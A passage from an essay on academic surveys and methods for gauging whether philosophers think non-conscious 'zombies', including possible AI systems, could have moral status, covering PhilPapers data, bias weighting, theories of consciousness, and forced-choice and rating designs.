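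24.41% of respondents think zombies are metaphysically possible, and 76.86% would not enter the experience machine. These figures add up to 101.27%, so between 1.27% and 24.41% of respondents hold both views. The share of those who think zombies are possible and would also refuse the machine could be anywhere from about one in twenty to all of them.

Even that lower limit is too high, because the two percentages have different denominators. They represent 393 people who think zombies are possible and 1,262 who would refuse the machine. Together that is 1,655 people, fewer than the 1,785 who completed the survey, so going by these totals, the two groups might not overlap.

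The same calculation can be tried on the two premises of Mogensen's short argument, that fulfilling a being's desires makes its life go better and that a being can have desires without consciousness. The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being was endorsed by 18.61%. Of those who answered the question about propositional attitudes, 66.75% chose either the representational or the dispositional view and nothing else. If both figures held for the same group of philosophers, between 0% and 18.61% of them would accept both.

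Adding objective list theorists raises the range but does not make it much more useful. The share who endorsed either desire satisfaction or an objective list, and nothing else, is 65.05%. Combined with the 66.75%, this implies that between 31.80% and 65.05% of philosophers would hold views about welfare and desire that permit a zombie to benefit from something. All of them could still agree with Chalmers that nothing is good for a being without consciousness, so the range is not an estimate of how many think that zombies matter.

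The formula cannot be applied to the moral question itself because there is no total for it. The 10.13% of respondents who endorse experientialism alone come closest to being committed to an answer. Even if all of them would say that a zombie cannot have moral status, the share of philosophers who would say that it can is anywhere from 0% to nearly 90%. Experientialists might also say that it can if they believe, as some environmental thinkers do about trees, that a thing can matter without having a welfare.

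Bourget and Chalmers have the individual answers and have published many correlations, which narrow the range for pairs of questions they asked, but nobody can calculate correlations with answers that respondents never gave.

### Correcting for who answered

The calculations so far use the percentages without adjustment, although 77% of the philosophers on the list did not complete the survey. Bourget and Chalmers distinguish two kinds of selection bias. Respondent bias arises because people who take the survey differ from people who don't. Enthusiast bias arises because respondents who answer more than 50 questions differ from those who stop at 50.

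Enthusiast bias affects only the pool of 60 specialised questions. Everyone had to answer ten of these, assigned at random, so Bourget and Chalmers could correct for the bias by looking only at people who answered a question as part of their compulsory 50, which excludes anyone who sought the question out.

Correcting for respondent bias is harder because it requires information about people who did not respond. Bourget and Chalmers used the PhilPeople database to estimate each philosopher's specialism from their publications and their gender from their first name. The share of specialists in the group of fields that includes metaphysics and epistemology was 1.54 times as large among respondents as on the list. The ratio was 0.73 for historians of philosophy, 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women. Bourget and Chalmers then weighted the answers to match the list, so a woman who works on the history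 of philosophy counts for more in the corrected results than a man who works on metaphysics.

The table below shows how much this changed the answers most relevant to zombies. The percentages are lower than those given earlier because they are shares of everyone who saw the question, including people who skipped it. For consciousness and well-being, the uncorrected figures already exclude the enthusiasts.

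| Answer | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies inconceivable | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Zombies conceivable but not possible | 32.9% | 32.66% |
| Zombies metaphysically possible | 22.0% | 20.19% |
| Physicalism | 50.4% | 48.53% |
| Dualism about consciousness | 17.9% | 15.12% |
| Functionalism about consciousness | 30.9% | 28.89% |
| Experientialism about well-being | 11.0% | 11.06% |
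| Objective list theory of well-being | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Would not enter the experience machine | 70.7% | 68.3% |

The correction changes none of these figures by as much as three percentage points. It changes only two answers in the whole survey by more than five points, and one of them is the representational view of propositional attitudes, which falls from 30.9% to 24.75%. The evidence on whether philosophers think zombies could have desires is therefore among the least secure in the survey, although the phenomenal view stays at about 5% either way.

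Weighting works only if the philosophers who answered have similar views to those of the same gender and specialism who did not. Bourget and Chalmers could not check this, and they think other biases are likely to remain. For example, a historian who is fascinated by zombies may be more willing to answer 50 questions than one who finds them silly, and no database records these attitudes. The 900 respondents who favour physicalism make up 12% of the list. To say that about half of the profession favours physicalism is to assume that the 5,900 philosophers who did not respond hold broadly similar views.

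The gap between specialists and other philosophers varied widely by question. Leaving aside "other" answers, 27% of philosophers of mind found zombies inconceivable, compared with 20% of other philosophers. The desire theory of well-being was favoured by 20% of specialists in value theory and 27% of non-specialists. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists were theists, compared with 17% of non-specialists. These gaps vary too much to predict how specialists in moral status would differ from their colleagues on zombies.

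### Consciousness scientists

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, reported the views of 166 consciousness researchers on the foundations of their field. They distributed a 22-question questionnaire at the 2018 and 2019 annual meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

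The best-known result is about machines. Perez and Long (2023) note in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that only 3% of the researchers surveyed by Francken's team answered "no" when asked whether machines such as robots could have consciousness, now or in the future. Over two thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes". In Bourget and Chalmers's PhilPapers Survey, 39% of 1,092 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Philosophers may seem more doubtful partly because the questions differed. Francken's team asked whether machines could be conscious, while Bourget and Chalmers asked whether some future ones will be, and a person can say yes to the first and no to the second. Perez and Long also note that philosophers of mind were more favourable than philosophers in general,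 with a slight majority for future AI consciousness and fewer than 10% rejecting it outright.

Like other surveys about machine consciousness, this one doesn't show what respondents would think of a machine that feels nothing. The scientists' expertise also doesn't obviously carry over to ethics. When Francken's team asked how best to check whether someone has consciously perceived something, respondents preferred methods that rely on people's own reports. A zombie that behaved exactly like a human would give the same reports, so these methods wouldn't detect it. Even with a perfect test for consciousness, scientists would still need a moral argument to decide what people owe a being that failed it.

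Both surveys predate the current generation of AI. In 2020, 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, whereas about half of the academics Moradi's team surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to today's language models. The groups and questions differ, so the gap does not measure how far opinion has moved, but figures on AI from 2018 to 2020 are now best treated as historical. Views on older philosophical questions change more slowly. Among comparable departments, the share of philosophers whose only answer was that zombies are metaphysically possible fell from 23% in the first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, to 20% in 2020.

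### Experts on digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a more recent but much smaller survey of 67 experts. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Only 27 of the 67 worked in academia. Caviola and Saad recruited them largely through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. They refer readers to a survey of AI researchers by Dreksler and colleagues for a more representative sample.

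The main figure, a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, covers only systems with subjective experience, as do the forecasts that use the same definition. But the experts also gave their opinion on non-conscious systems in two other questions.

The question in these surveys that comes closest to the zombie question is from Caviola and Saad, who asked how likely it is that a computer system could have no capacity for subjective experience and still have the capacity for welfare. They defined the capacity for welfare as being able to be benefited or harmed in a way that is "inherently morally significant", so the question is very close to asking how likely it is that a non-conscious computer could have moral status. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.7%.

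The difference between the two averages shows that a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest. The middle half of the answers spanned about 28 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of respondents must have put the probability at 28% or more. The 10% median does not mean that 10% of experts accept the agency view, because a group in which everyone slightly doubts the consciousness requirement could have the same median as one in which most people have almost no doubt and a few reject it.

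The other question was what proportion of all computer welfare in 2040 would belong to systems without subjective experience, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by then. The median answer was 2% and the mean was 17.7%. Some respondents reasoned that non-conscious systems could have large expected welfare because there would be so many of them, even if they probably have none. Others thought that such systems would have little welfare even if they had any, because feelings contribute far more to welfare than anything a non-conscious being could have.

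These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Only 50 of the 67 experts answered the question about possibility, whereas 66 answered the one about digital minds. Several admitted they had hardly thought about the matter, and some found the idea of welfare without experience unintelligible. At least one misunderstood the question as asking how much a computer could help humans. Those who thought welfare requires experience tended to state this as a conviction, sometimes with near certainty, and said very little about desires, agency or other sources of welfare that philosophers have proposed.

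The question also differs from one about a zombie because it doesn't describe the computer's desires, plans or friendships. Respondents who pictured a pocket calculator were therefore judging something different from those who pictured something like Kagan's robots. Caviola and Saad had also told participants to consider only welfare capacities at least roughly as high as a typical human's, so an expert who thought that a non-conscious system could matter about as much as a rabbit had a reason to give a low number.

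With these reservations, the low estimates fit Shepherd's impression that most people who work on the subject accept the consciousness requirement. They are harder to reconcile with the PhilPapers survey, in which only 13% of philosophers endorsed the view that a life goes well or badly solely because of its experiences. If so many philosophers think other things are good for people, one might expect experts to find it more likely that something could be good for a being without experience.

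Perhaps the two groups disagree, since most of the 67 were not philosophers. But the same person could also hold both views. Someone who agrees with Chalmers would reject experientialism and still say that a computer without experience almost certainly has no welfare. To find out how many philosophers think this way, researchers would have to ask the same respondents both questions.

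## How answers depend on views about consciousness

If researchers asked the same people about both consciousness and the moral status of zombies, dualists should be the most likely to say that zombies don't matter morally and illusionists the least likely, with physicalists who believe in phenomenal consciousness somewhere in between. But there are replies to all the arguments behind this expectation, and a respondent who accepts a reply could give the opposite answer.

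### Dualism

If dualism is true, a person and their exact physical duplicate could differ only in that one of them has experiences. This would be a very deep difference, because consciousness would be a basic, nonphysical feature of the world. Consciousness is therefore an obvious place for a dualist to draw the line for moral status. The line also looks sharp, because many people can't make sense of the idea that it could be neither true nor false that a creature is conscious.

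People who think zombies are possible have a reason to be dualists, and so tend to hold that moral status requires consciousness. As expected, Chalmers, who made the zombie argument against physicalism famous, defends this requirement.

But a basic difference need not be morally important. Electric charge is a basic feature in physics, yet hardly anyone thinks charged particles matter for their own sake. A dualist who thinks the difference matters morally must also claim that consciousness is the kind of basic feature that makes a being matter, which doesn't follow from dualism.

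It is also doubtful that merely being conscious could make so large a moral difference. If a zombie with friends, virtues and a good education were given a single unchanging experience of plain blue, it would be conscious, but it is hard to believe that it would go from counting for nothing to counting as much as a human. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) discusses a similar case, an animal whose only experience is one of slight brightness, and thinks this experience plausibly does nothing to raise the priority of the animal's interests.

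Birch suggests that consciousness makes a moral difference when a being's interests register in its experience. An animal feels pain when something injures it, and a Vulcan who feels neither good nor bad can still be aware that a project it endorses has failed. In an experience of constant blue, no interests register. A dualist could accept Birch's suggestion, but would then be making moral status depend on a relation between consciousness and the rest of the mind, and a zombie is supposed to have the rest of the mind.

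Some dualists think that consciousness has no effect on the body. They must accept that a zombie's novels, promises and quarrels would have the same causes as a human's. Some of them might conclude that a zombie's life would contain nothing valuable, while others might conclude that it would contain most of what people admire in a human life.

### Physicalism

If physicalism is true, consciousness is one physical or functional property among many, and it is harder to say why that property should decide who matters. According to global workspace theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, information in the brain becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to many specialised systems at once. A being whose specialised systems sent the same information directly to one another, with no central store, might make the same plans as a human and pursue them just as hard,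 but it would feel nothing if the theory is right. If consciousness decides who matters, whether it is wrong to kill this being would depend on how information moves between its systems. People probably wouldn't have chosen the central store as the basis of morality if nobody had called it "consciousness".

Other theories have the same difficulty. Birch's example is the hypothesis that conscious states are patterns of activity between the thalamus and the cortex, supported by a certain type of cell in the fifth layer of the cortex. It would be surprising if the moral difference between a person and a thing depended on those cells.

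Physicalism also tends to make the boundary between conscious and non-conscious beings unclear. The layers of the cortex evolved gradually, so some ancestors of mammals probably had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. Birch thinks materialists who tie consciousness to a layered cortex should also accept borderline cases of consciousness, even though this is counterintuitive.

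Birch finds a more serious problem for physicalists who say that zombies are conceivable but not possible, a position called type-B materialism. On this view, the concept of phenomenal consciousness refers to some physical property, though we cannot discover which by reasoning alone. He argues that nothing settles whether it refers to a property of neurons that only mammals have or to a more abstract functional property that many other animals share. There would then be no fact about whether birds, fish, insects and octopuses are conscious, or whether their interests deserve the priority that consciousness brings.

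A silicon functional duplicate of a human would also have the functional property but no neurons, so it would be indeterminate whether it is a zombie. Someone deciding whether to switch it off might prefer to consider what it wants, since the question of whether it is conscious would have no answer.

A physicalist can resist these arguments, because finding out what something is made of does not show that it is unimportant. Birch takes materialism seriously but still gives consciousness a special role. Under his "higher priority principle", interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. This is roughly the comparison between a human and a humanlike zombie.

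Birch considers whether representing things as good or bad could be enough for moral status without consciousness. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the amounts appeared subliminally, which suggests the brain can assign value unconsciously. But a reinforcement learning algorithm, a program that learns from numerical rewards, also represents value, and Birch thinks this gives its interests no moral significance, because one can still ask whether it feels anything. He doesn't explain why feeling should matter so much, and allows that there may be no explanation, since every moral theory has to leave something unexplained and a physicalist may accept this as basic.

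We can't infer from the principle how Birch would answer a survey about zombies, because he designed it to be acceptable both to people who think a non-conscious being's interests count for nothing and to people who think they count for something. Some in the second group could hold that a conscious being's interests always come first, however many zombies are on the other side, and others that they count only several times as much as a zombie's.

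Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, investigates which beings merit moral concern. He chose to investigate phenomenal consciousness as the criterion, even though he assumes physicalism, functionalism and illusionism and so ought to be among the people most willing to grant that a zombie could matter. He doesn't rule out other criteria, but he writes that if a fish isn't conscious, he is not sure he cares whether its preferences are satisfied, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins its matches.

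Muehlhauser's view of ethics makes this combination easier to understand. He takes his moral judgements to be about what he would value if he were better informed, rather than about objective moral facts. He therefore needs to show only that he would still care about consciousness once he knew what it was, not that it marks a deep division in nature. According to PhilPeople, 26% of 1,719 philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism, broadly the view that there are no objective moral facts, so many philosophers could say something similar. The 62% who favoured moral realism would have to claim that a particular physical property has this importance whatever anyone values.

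Physicalists who base moral status on agency instead of consciousness also face a problem. If physicalism is true, wanting something is a physical or functional property too, and many other properties closely resemble it. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer describes a scale of desires that runs from a bacterium, which might count as valuing some conditions over others, to a person who wants a friend to flourish and wants to keep wanting it. Deciding where on this scale moral status begins is at least as hard as deciding which brain process deserves it.

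Physicalism seems to weaken the case for any single boundary for moral status more than it supports the agency view. Some physicalists will accept that moral status comes in degrees and depends on several properties, and they would probably say that a humanlike zombie has partial status. A survey that offered only "yes" and "no" would count them as agreeing with Kagan.

### Illusionism

If strong illusionism and the consciousness requirement are both true, nobody has moral status. Kammerer has called this the "normative challenge" for strong illusionism.

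Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, so an illusionist who thinks that humans matter must reject the view that moral status requires it. To an illusionist, an exact physical duplicate of a human without phenomenal consciousness is just like any actual human, so if humans have full moral status, the duplicate does too. Illusionism, together with the belief that humans matter, therefore comes close to entailing that zombies would have moral status, whereas dualism and physicalism only make certain answers more attractive.

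Kammerer accepts this result and would base ethics on desires. He thinks people came to regard sentience as the foundation of morality because introspection seemed to put the value of some experiences, such as the badness of pain, beyond doubt. But if introspection misleads us about what pain is, he argues, we have less reason to trust it about how much pain matters. He also points out that people distinguish sharply between felt pain and its nearest unfelt equivalent. Patients care a great deal about whether they feel pain during an operation, but if the anaesthetic works, they hardly worry about any similar unconscious states in their brains. For an illusionist, this contrast can't depend on a phenomenal quality that only felt pain has.

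Kammerer directs part of this argument at materialists who think consciousness is real but differs from how it seems. They could answer that people can be wrong about the nature of something but right about its value. For example, scientists who thought heat was a fluid still had good reason to avoid burns.

The argument may also count against his own proposal. Hunger, fear and moral conviction seem important at least partly because people feel them, and many people think an unconscious desire is no more important than an unconscious pain. If we can't trust introspection to show that pain matters, it is unclear why we should trust our sense that desires do.

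An illusionist can keep more of ordinary morality by valuing the states that other people call conscious. Frankish uses the term "quasi-phenomenal properties" for the physical and functional properties that people detect when they look inward and mistake for phenomenal ones. Perhaps these properties make pain bad. Humans and their exact duplicates would then have moral status. But a robot with humanlike goals might lack these properties, and an illusionist of this kind could deny the robot moral status, just as a defender of the consciousness requirement would.

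Muehlhauser seems close to this position. He thinks there is something it is like to be a person, doubts there is something it is like to be a chess computer, and regards the difference as morally important. He also thinks intuition misleads people about some features of consciousness, which puts him nearer to the milder view that consciousness is real but not what it appears to be. If a survey offered illusionism as a single option, he and Kammerer might both choose it but disagree about whether zombies have moral status.

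The PhilPapers results suggest that this isn't unusual. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 95% of 1,092 respondents accepted or leaned towards including adult humans, and only two (0.18%) rejected or leaned against it. Some of the 46 eliminativists, the respondents closest to strong illusionism, may not have answered this question. But most eliminativists seem reluctant to say that people aren't conscious, presumably because they use the word for something other than phenomenal consciousness. They may also attach moral importance to that other thing.

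Another response is to reject illusionism on moral grounds. Birch remarks that ethicists need not worry too much about the normative challenge, since they can avoid it by denying strong illusionism. Someone who is certain that babies matter, and nearly certain that only conscious beings do, has a moral reason to think that illusionism is false.

A few people might accept that nobody has moral status. About 5% of 1,024 respondents to the PhilPapers Survey favoured moral error theory, on which ordinary moral claims are systematically false. An illusionist who agreed with them would say that neither zombies nor humans have moral status.

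### People who are undecided

Many academics are unsure which view of consciousness is true, and their answers about zombies should reflect this. For example, a hypothetical philosopher might give dualism a probability of 40%, physicalism with real phenomenal consciousness 55% and illusionism 5%. She might also think the chance that a humanlike zombie could matter is 10% if dualism is true, 30% if that form of physicalism is true and 90% if illusionism is true. Her overall probability would then be 0.40 × 10% + 0.55 × 30% + 0.05 × 90% = 25%.

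A colleague who agrees with her about all three cases but is certain of dualism would put the probability at 10%. Their different views about consciousness would show up in a survey that asked for a probability, but not in one that asked for a yes or no, because both would presumably say no.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, set a lower bar by assuming that a system merits moral consideration if, given our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests in its own right. By this standard, even a convinced dualist might agree that a zombie merits moral consideration, since a 10% chance that it has such interests is not negligible. Whether a respondent's view of consciousness affects their answer could therefore depend on whether the survey asks if zombies have moral status or if people should take zombies' interests into account.

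Views about consciousness also affect which beings people regard as zombies. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer system that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers to copy the causal structure of the human brain. A functionalist who thought the copy sufficiently detailed would say Emma is conscious, while someone who identifies consciousness with a property of living neurons would say she isn't. They could agree about whether moral status requires consciousness and still disagree about whether it is wrong to delete her. A survey that described Emma without specifying whether she feels anything would mix up disagreement about whether she is conscious with disagreement about whether moral status requires consciousness.

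### What the published correlations show

No survey has directly asked academics whether zombies would have moral status, so we can't compare the answers of physicalists, dualists and illusionists. The PhilPapers Survey can only show whether some of the other views in these arguments are correlated.

Bourget and Chalmers published correlations from the 2009 survey, which 931 philosophers from their target departments answered. A correlation coefficient of 1 means that two answers always go together, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that they always go in opposite directions. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists 0.497 for non-physicalism about the mind and non-naturalism about philosophy, 0.393 for physicalism and atheism, and 0.386 for non-physicalism and libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism.

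These are among the strongest links in the survey, but they leave room for a lot of disagreement. PhilPeople's *Free will*, a page of results from 2020, has a table that illustrates this, with a coefficient of 0.45. In that table, 55% of respondents who accepted libertarianism (167 of 301) also accepted a particular answer to another main question, compared with 12% of those who rejected libertarianism (147 of 1,230). Even with this large difference, nearly half of the libertarians didn't give the expected answer.

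With this many respondents, much weaker links can also be statistically significant. In another table on the same page, the coefficient is 0.16 and the p-value is below 0.0001, so chance alone would very rarely produce a link this strong. But 59% of those who accepted libertarianism gave the other answer, as did 37% of those who rejected it. A "highly significant" relation between dualism and views about zombies' moral status might be no stronger than this.

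Philosophers' views on whether zombies are possible correlate with their views about the mind. Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* (2021), an article on a philosophy news site, describes a study that gave 314 professional philosophers the PhilPapers questions along with measures of personality, numeracy and well-being. One cluster of beliefs, "anti-naturalism", includes non-physicalism, the metaphysical possibility of zombies, belief in God, libertarian free will and non-naturalism. The link between non-physicalism and the possibility of zombies is expected, since that possibility is supposed to refute physicalism. The cluster is not evidence of what philosophers think we would owe zombies.

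In the 2020 survey, about 556 philosophers accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, but only 393 thought that zombies are metaphysically possible, so at least 163 non-physicalists gave some other answer about zombies or skipped the question. Researchers studying how metaphysical views affect moral ones therefore could not use the belief that zombies are possible as a substitute for non-physicalism.

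The well-being question allows a rough check on another part of the prediction. If dualists thought consciousness was the source of all value, many of them would probably be experientialists about well-being. Yet 22% of respondents favoured dualism about consciousness and only 13% favoured experientialism. If these shares held for a single group of philosophers, at least two-fifths of the dualists would not be experientialists, even if every experientialist were a dualist. This doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because a dualist might agree with Chalmers that many things besides experience can be good for a being, but only if that being has experiences.

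The survey's question about the "hard problem" of consciousness might predict views about zombies better than its question about physicalism. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with any experience at all. According to PhilPeople, 62% of 998 respondents thought that there is such a problem and 30% thought that there isn't. Of the respondents to the mind question, 52% were physicalists. If both majorities held for the same group, at least 14% of the group would be physicalists who accept the hard problem, which is more than a quarter of the physicalists.

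Physicalists who think that consciousness is physical but still uniquely puzzling might be as inclined as dualists to give it a special place in ethics. Physicalists who see no hard problem have more reason to regard consciousness as one property among many. Researchers who compared only physicalists with dualists would average over this difference.

### Which view came first

Even a strong correlation would not show that people's views about consciousness shape their views about zombies, because the influence could go the other way. A philosopher who has always felt that a person's projects matter more than their sensations may find illusionism easier to accept, because it would require little change to their moral views. Another may reject it because they cannot believe that the badness of pain is an illusion. In both cases the moral view came first, but a survey would still find the correlation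 that the arguments predict.

Religious belief might also explain why some people both accept dualism and deny that zombies have moral status. Physicalists tend to be atheists, so a sample of dualists will probably contain an unusually large share of theists. Some theists think that humans matter because they have souls or because God made them in his image, and they might deny that zombies have moral status for that reason. It would then look as though dualism had led them to value consciousness. Comparing religious dualists with atheist dualists would help to separate these explanations if the sample included enough of both.

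A different common cause could hide a real effect of physicalism on views about zombies. Daily Nous reports that philosophers who were more interested in numbers were more likely to favour both physicalism and consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. Birch mentions hedonic utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, as an example of a theory that makes consciousness necessary for moral status. If physicalists were often hedonic utilitarians, many of them would say that zombies don't matter, whatever physicalism itself inclined them to think. Researchers could then find no difference between physicalists and dualists, even if physicalism had made each physicalist a little more sympathetic to zombies.

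An experiment would give better evidence about cause and effect. Researchers could randomly assign academics to read either a short case for illusionism or an unrelated text, then ask everyone about the moral status of zombies. A difference between the groups would show that the case for illusionism affected the answers, but few philosophers of mind are likely to change their view of consciousness after reading a short text.

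### The number of illusionists

Illusionists are the group for whom the prediction is strongest, and there are very few of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a survey of academics includes 15 illusionists and that 9 of them say that zombies could have moral status. The estimate is 60%, but 15 people are too few to fix the share among illusionists in general. One way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which is designed so that, if researchers repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. If p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people, the interval is

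(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 15, the centre is 0.728 / 1.256, or about 58%, and the margin on either side is 0.279 / 1.256, or about 22 percentage points. The interval runs from about 36% to about 80%. The result is therefore compatible with only a little over a third of illusionists thinking that zombies could matter, and with four in five thinking so.

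Suppose the same imaginary survey includes 450 physicalists who are not illusionists, and 180 of them (40%) say that zombies could have moral status. Their interval, about 36% to 45%, is much narrower than the illusionists' but lies almost entirely within it. If the two groups held the same views, chance would still produce a gap of 20 points or more about one time in eight. The survey would therefore be weak evidence that the groups differ, even though a newspaper could accurately report that illusionists were 50% more likely than other physicalists to say that zombies could have moral status.

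If 4.5% of philosophers are illusionists, as the figure for eliminativism suggests, a random sample would need about 330 people to include 15 illusionists. If all 46 eliminativists in the PhilPapers Survey had answered a question about zombies and 28 had said yes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 74%. To reduce the margin of error to about 10 percentage points, researchers would need around 92 illusionists, and so more than 2,000 respondents, compared with 1,785 in the PhilPapers Survey.

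Inviting known illusionists by name could save researchers a lot of time, but it could also bias the sample. The easiest illusionists to find are those who have published on the subject, and they are the most likely to have had to defend illusionism against the normative challenge. Someone who came to illusionism through neuroscience and has never thought about its ethical consequences might answer quite differently, but would not be invited.

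## Direct questions compared with forced choices

Researchers could ask academics directly whether a being without consciousness, such as a zombie, can have moral status. They could instead use a forced choice, in which respondents decide which of two beings or groups to save. Or they could have respondents rate many beings for consciousness and for moral status, and measure how closely the two ratings correlate.

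Direct questions, forced choices and rating scales can give different results for the same person. A philosopher might say that only conscious beings matter, but choose to let a chicken die to save a planet of zombies, and rate a forest's moral status at 40 out of 100. She may be inconsistent, or she may have been cautious in the forced choice and taken the rating scale to cover anything worth protecting. A researcher would record her as a supporter of the consciousness requirement based on the direct question, a doubter based on the forced choice, and an opponent based on the rating.

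### Zombies on the tracks

Chalmers tests intuitions about zombies with trolley cases, which would also work as survey questions. He sets aside any good the zombies might do for others, since that would be a reason to save them for someone else's sake.

| On the tracks | Choice | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One human, one zombie | Save the human | Consciousness counts for something |
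| One human, one zombie | Neither choice is better | Consciousness adds nothing to what the two have in common, so the zombie has full moral status |
| One human, five zombies | Save the human | Zombies lack full moral status |
| One human, five zombies | Save the zombies | Zombies matter a good deal, perhaps as much as humans |
| One chicken, a planet of zombies | Save the chicken | Zombies have no moral status |
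| One chicken, a planet of zombies | Save the planet | Zombies have at least partial moral status, or the respondent is being cautious |

Suppose that a zombie's life counts *w* times as much as a human's and that the value of lives adds up. Someone who saves one human rather than five zombies must think *w* is below 0.2. Someone who thinks a zombie counts half as much as a human would save the five zombies, and so would someone who thinks it counts equally. Chalmers suggests then asking anyone who saves the five to choose between one human and one zombie, which would distinguish these two views.

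The chicken case is more sensitive. If the planet has eight billion zombies, a chicken counts a thousandth as much as a human, and the value of lives adds up, then saving the chicken implies that a zombie counts less than one eight-trillionth as much as a human, which is practically nothing. But some people who accept Birch's principle that conscious beings' interests have higher priority may think those interests come first no matter how many zombies are on the other side. They would save the chicken and still hold that zombies matter for their own sake, for example that it would be wrong to kill one for fun. A survey that relied on the chicken case would wrongly count them as denying zombies any moral status.

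Chalmers's judgement that one should save the human is strongest when there is only one zombie and somewhat weaker when there are five. He concludes that there is a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal, and a weaker one that full or partial moral status requires it. He has presented the paper at more than a dozen universities and colleges but gives no counts, so his remarks about what other people would choose are impressions.

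In the chicken case, he would be uncomfortable about killing the zombies, partly because he isn't sure they don't matter. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that they do, which is enough to justify saving a thousand zombies. For eight billion zombies, a chance of one in eight billion would be enough. Almost anyone who weighs risks this way would save the planet, even if they are nearly certain that the consciousness requirement is true.

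Changing the number of zombies would not solve this problem. One respondent might be certain that a zombie matters a thousandth as much as a chicken. Another might think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it matters as much as a chicken, and that otherwise it does not matter at all. If both maximise expected value, they will make the same choice for every number of zombies, although only the first believes that zombies have moral status. Asking respondents directly how likely it is that zombies have moral status would distinguish the two.

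Chalmers also suggests a second explanation for his discomfort. Zombies can arguably be intelligent, rational agents whose thoughts are about things, and these features might give them some moral status without consciousness. Even partial status could be enough for a planet of zombies to outweigh a chicken. He therefore doesn't know whether he is reluctant to kill the zombies because he doubts his theory or because he senses that it is wrong, and survey respondents may not know the source of their own reluctance either.

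Chalmers asks whether it would be permissible to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being who never feels good or bad, to save an hour's drive. He finds the idea monstrous. Asking the same question about a zombie would test for partial moral status without assuming anything about how lives add up, because it doesn't weigh one life against another. Caution could still affect the answers, since an hour is little to give up to avoid even a slight risk of doing something terrible.

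All these cases involve killing, which may favour the agency view. Death ends a zombie's plans, whereas torture would cause it no felt pain and could leave its plans intact. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* shows how researchers could test killing and torture separately. In the study, 163 psychology students at the University of Warwick imagined that criminals had captured a person, an orangutan, a dog, a cow, an ant, a pigeon and an octopus. Half the design concerned painless killing, and the other half painful torture followed by release. Each student saw all 21 pairs and judged which victim's treatment was worse. If the list included a zombie, someone who holds that consciousness matters for pain but not for plans might rank it near the person for killing and near or below the ant for torture.

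### Rating many beings

Ratings don't require respondents to have a theory of moral status or to choose who dies. *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures* (2024) examined how the moral standing of various entities relates to the minds people perceive in them, with 1,255 participants in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, moral standing was most strongly related to perceived sentience, meaning the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Earlier evidence for this link was mixed and came overwhelmingly from North America and Europe.

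*The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, the version published in *Psychological Science*, contrasts sentience with agency, which it defines as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. A humanlike zombie would have plenty of agency but no sentience, so the strong relation between sentience and attributed moral standing seems to suggest that people would deny it moral standing. But that relation was found across a list of familiar entities, so it does not show that people give no weight to agency, or what they would think of a being with human-level agency and no sentience.

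*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) covers 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Its models use the agency and experience participants saw in an entity to predict how much they thought it mattered morally. Of the 325 pairs of entities, at least 90% differed significantly in moral concern, compared with 76% in perceived experience.

It is tempting to use such a model to predict how people would rate a zombie. In the simplest version, moral status is

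M = a + bA + cE

where A is perceived agency and E is perceived experience. Suppose, as an invented example, that both run from 0 to 100, a is 10, b is 0.2 and c is 0.6. A human with the maximum for both gets 90, and a stone with neither gets 10. A zombie with full agency and no experience gets 30, which looks like partial moral status.

Another model gives the human and the stone exactly the same scores:

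M = 10 + 0.008 × A × E

Now the zombie gets 10, the same as the stone. This model is close to Chalmers's own explanation of the consciousness requirement, which is that achieving goals has value only for a being that has experiences. The two models match exactly only for beings with the maximum of both capacities or none of either, so people's ratings of other beings could help researchers choose between them. AI systems might come closest to a zombie, if people see some agency and little experience in them, but nobody has yet met a machine with the friendships and long-term plans of a humanlike zombie. To be confident about how people would rate such a being, researchers would need to describe it to respondents and ask.

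### All three methods on the same public

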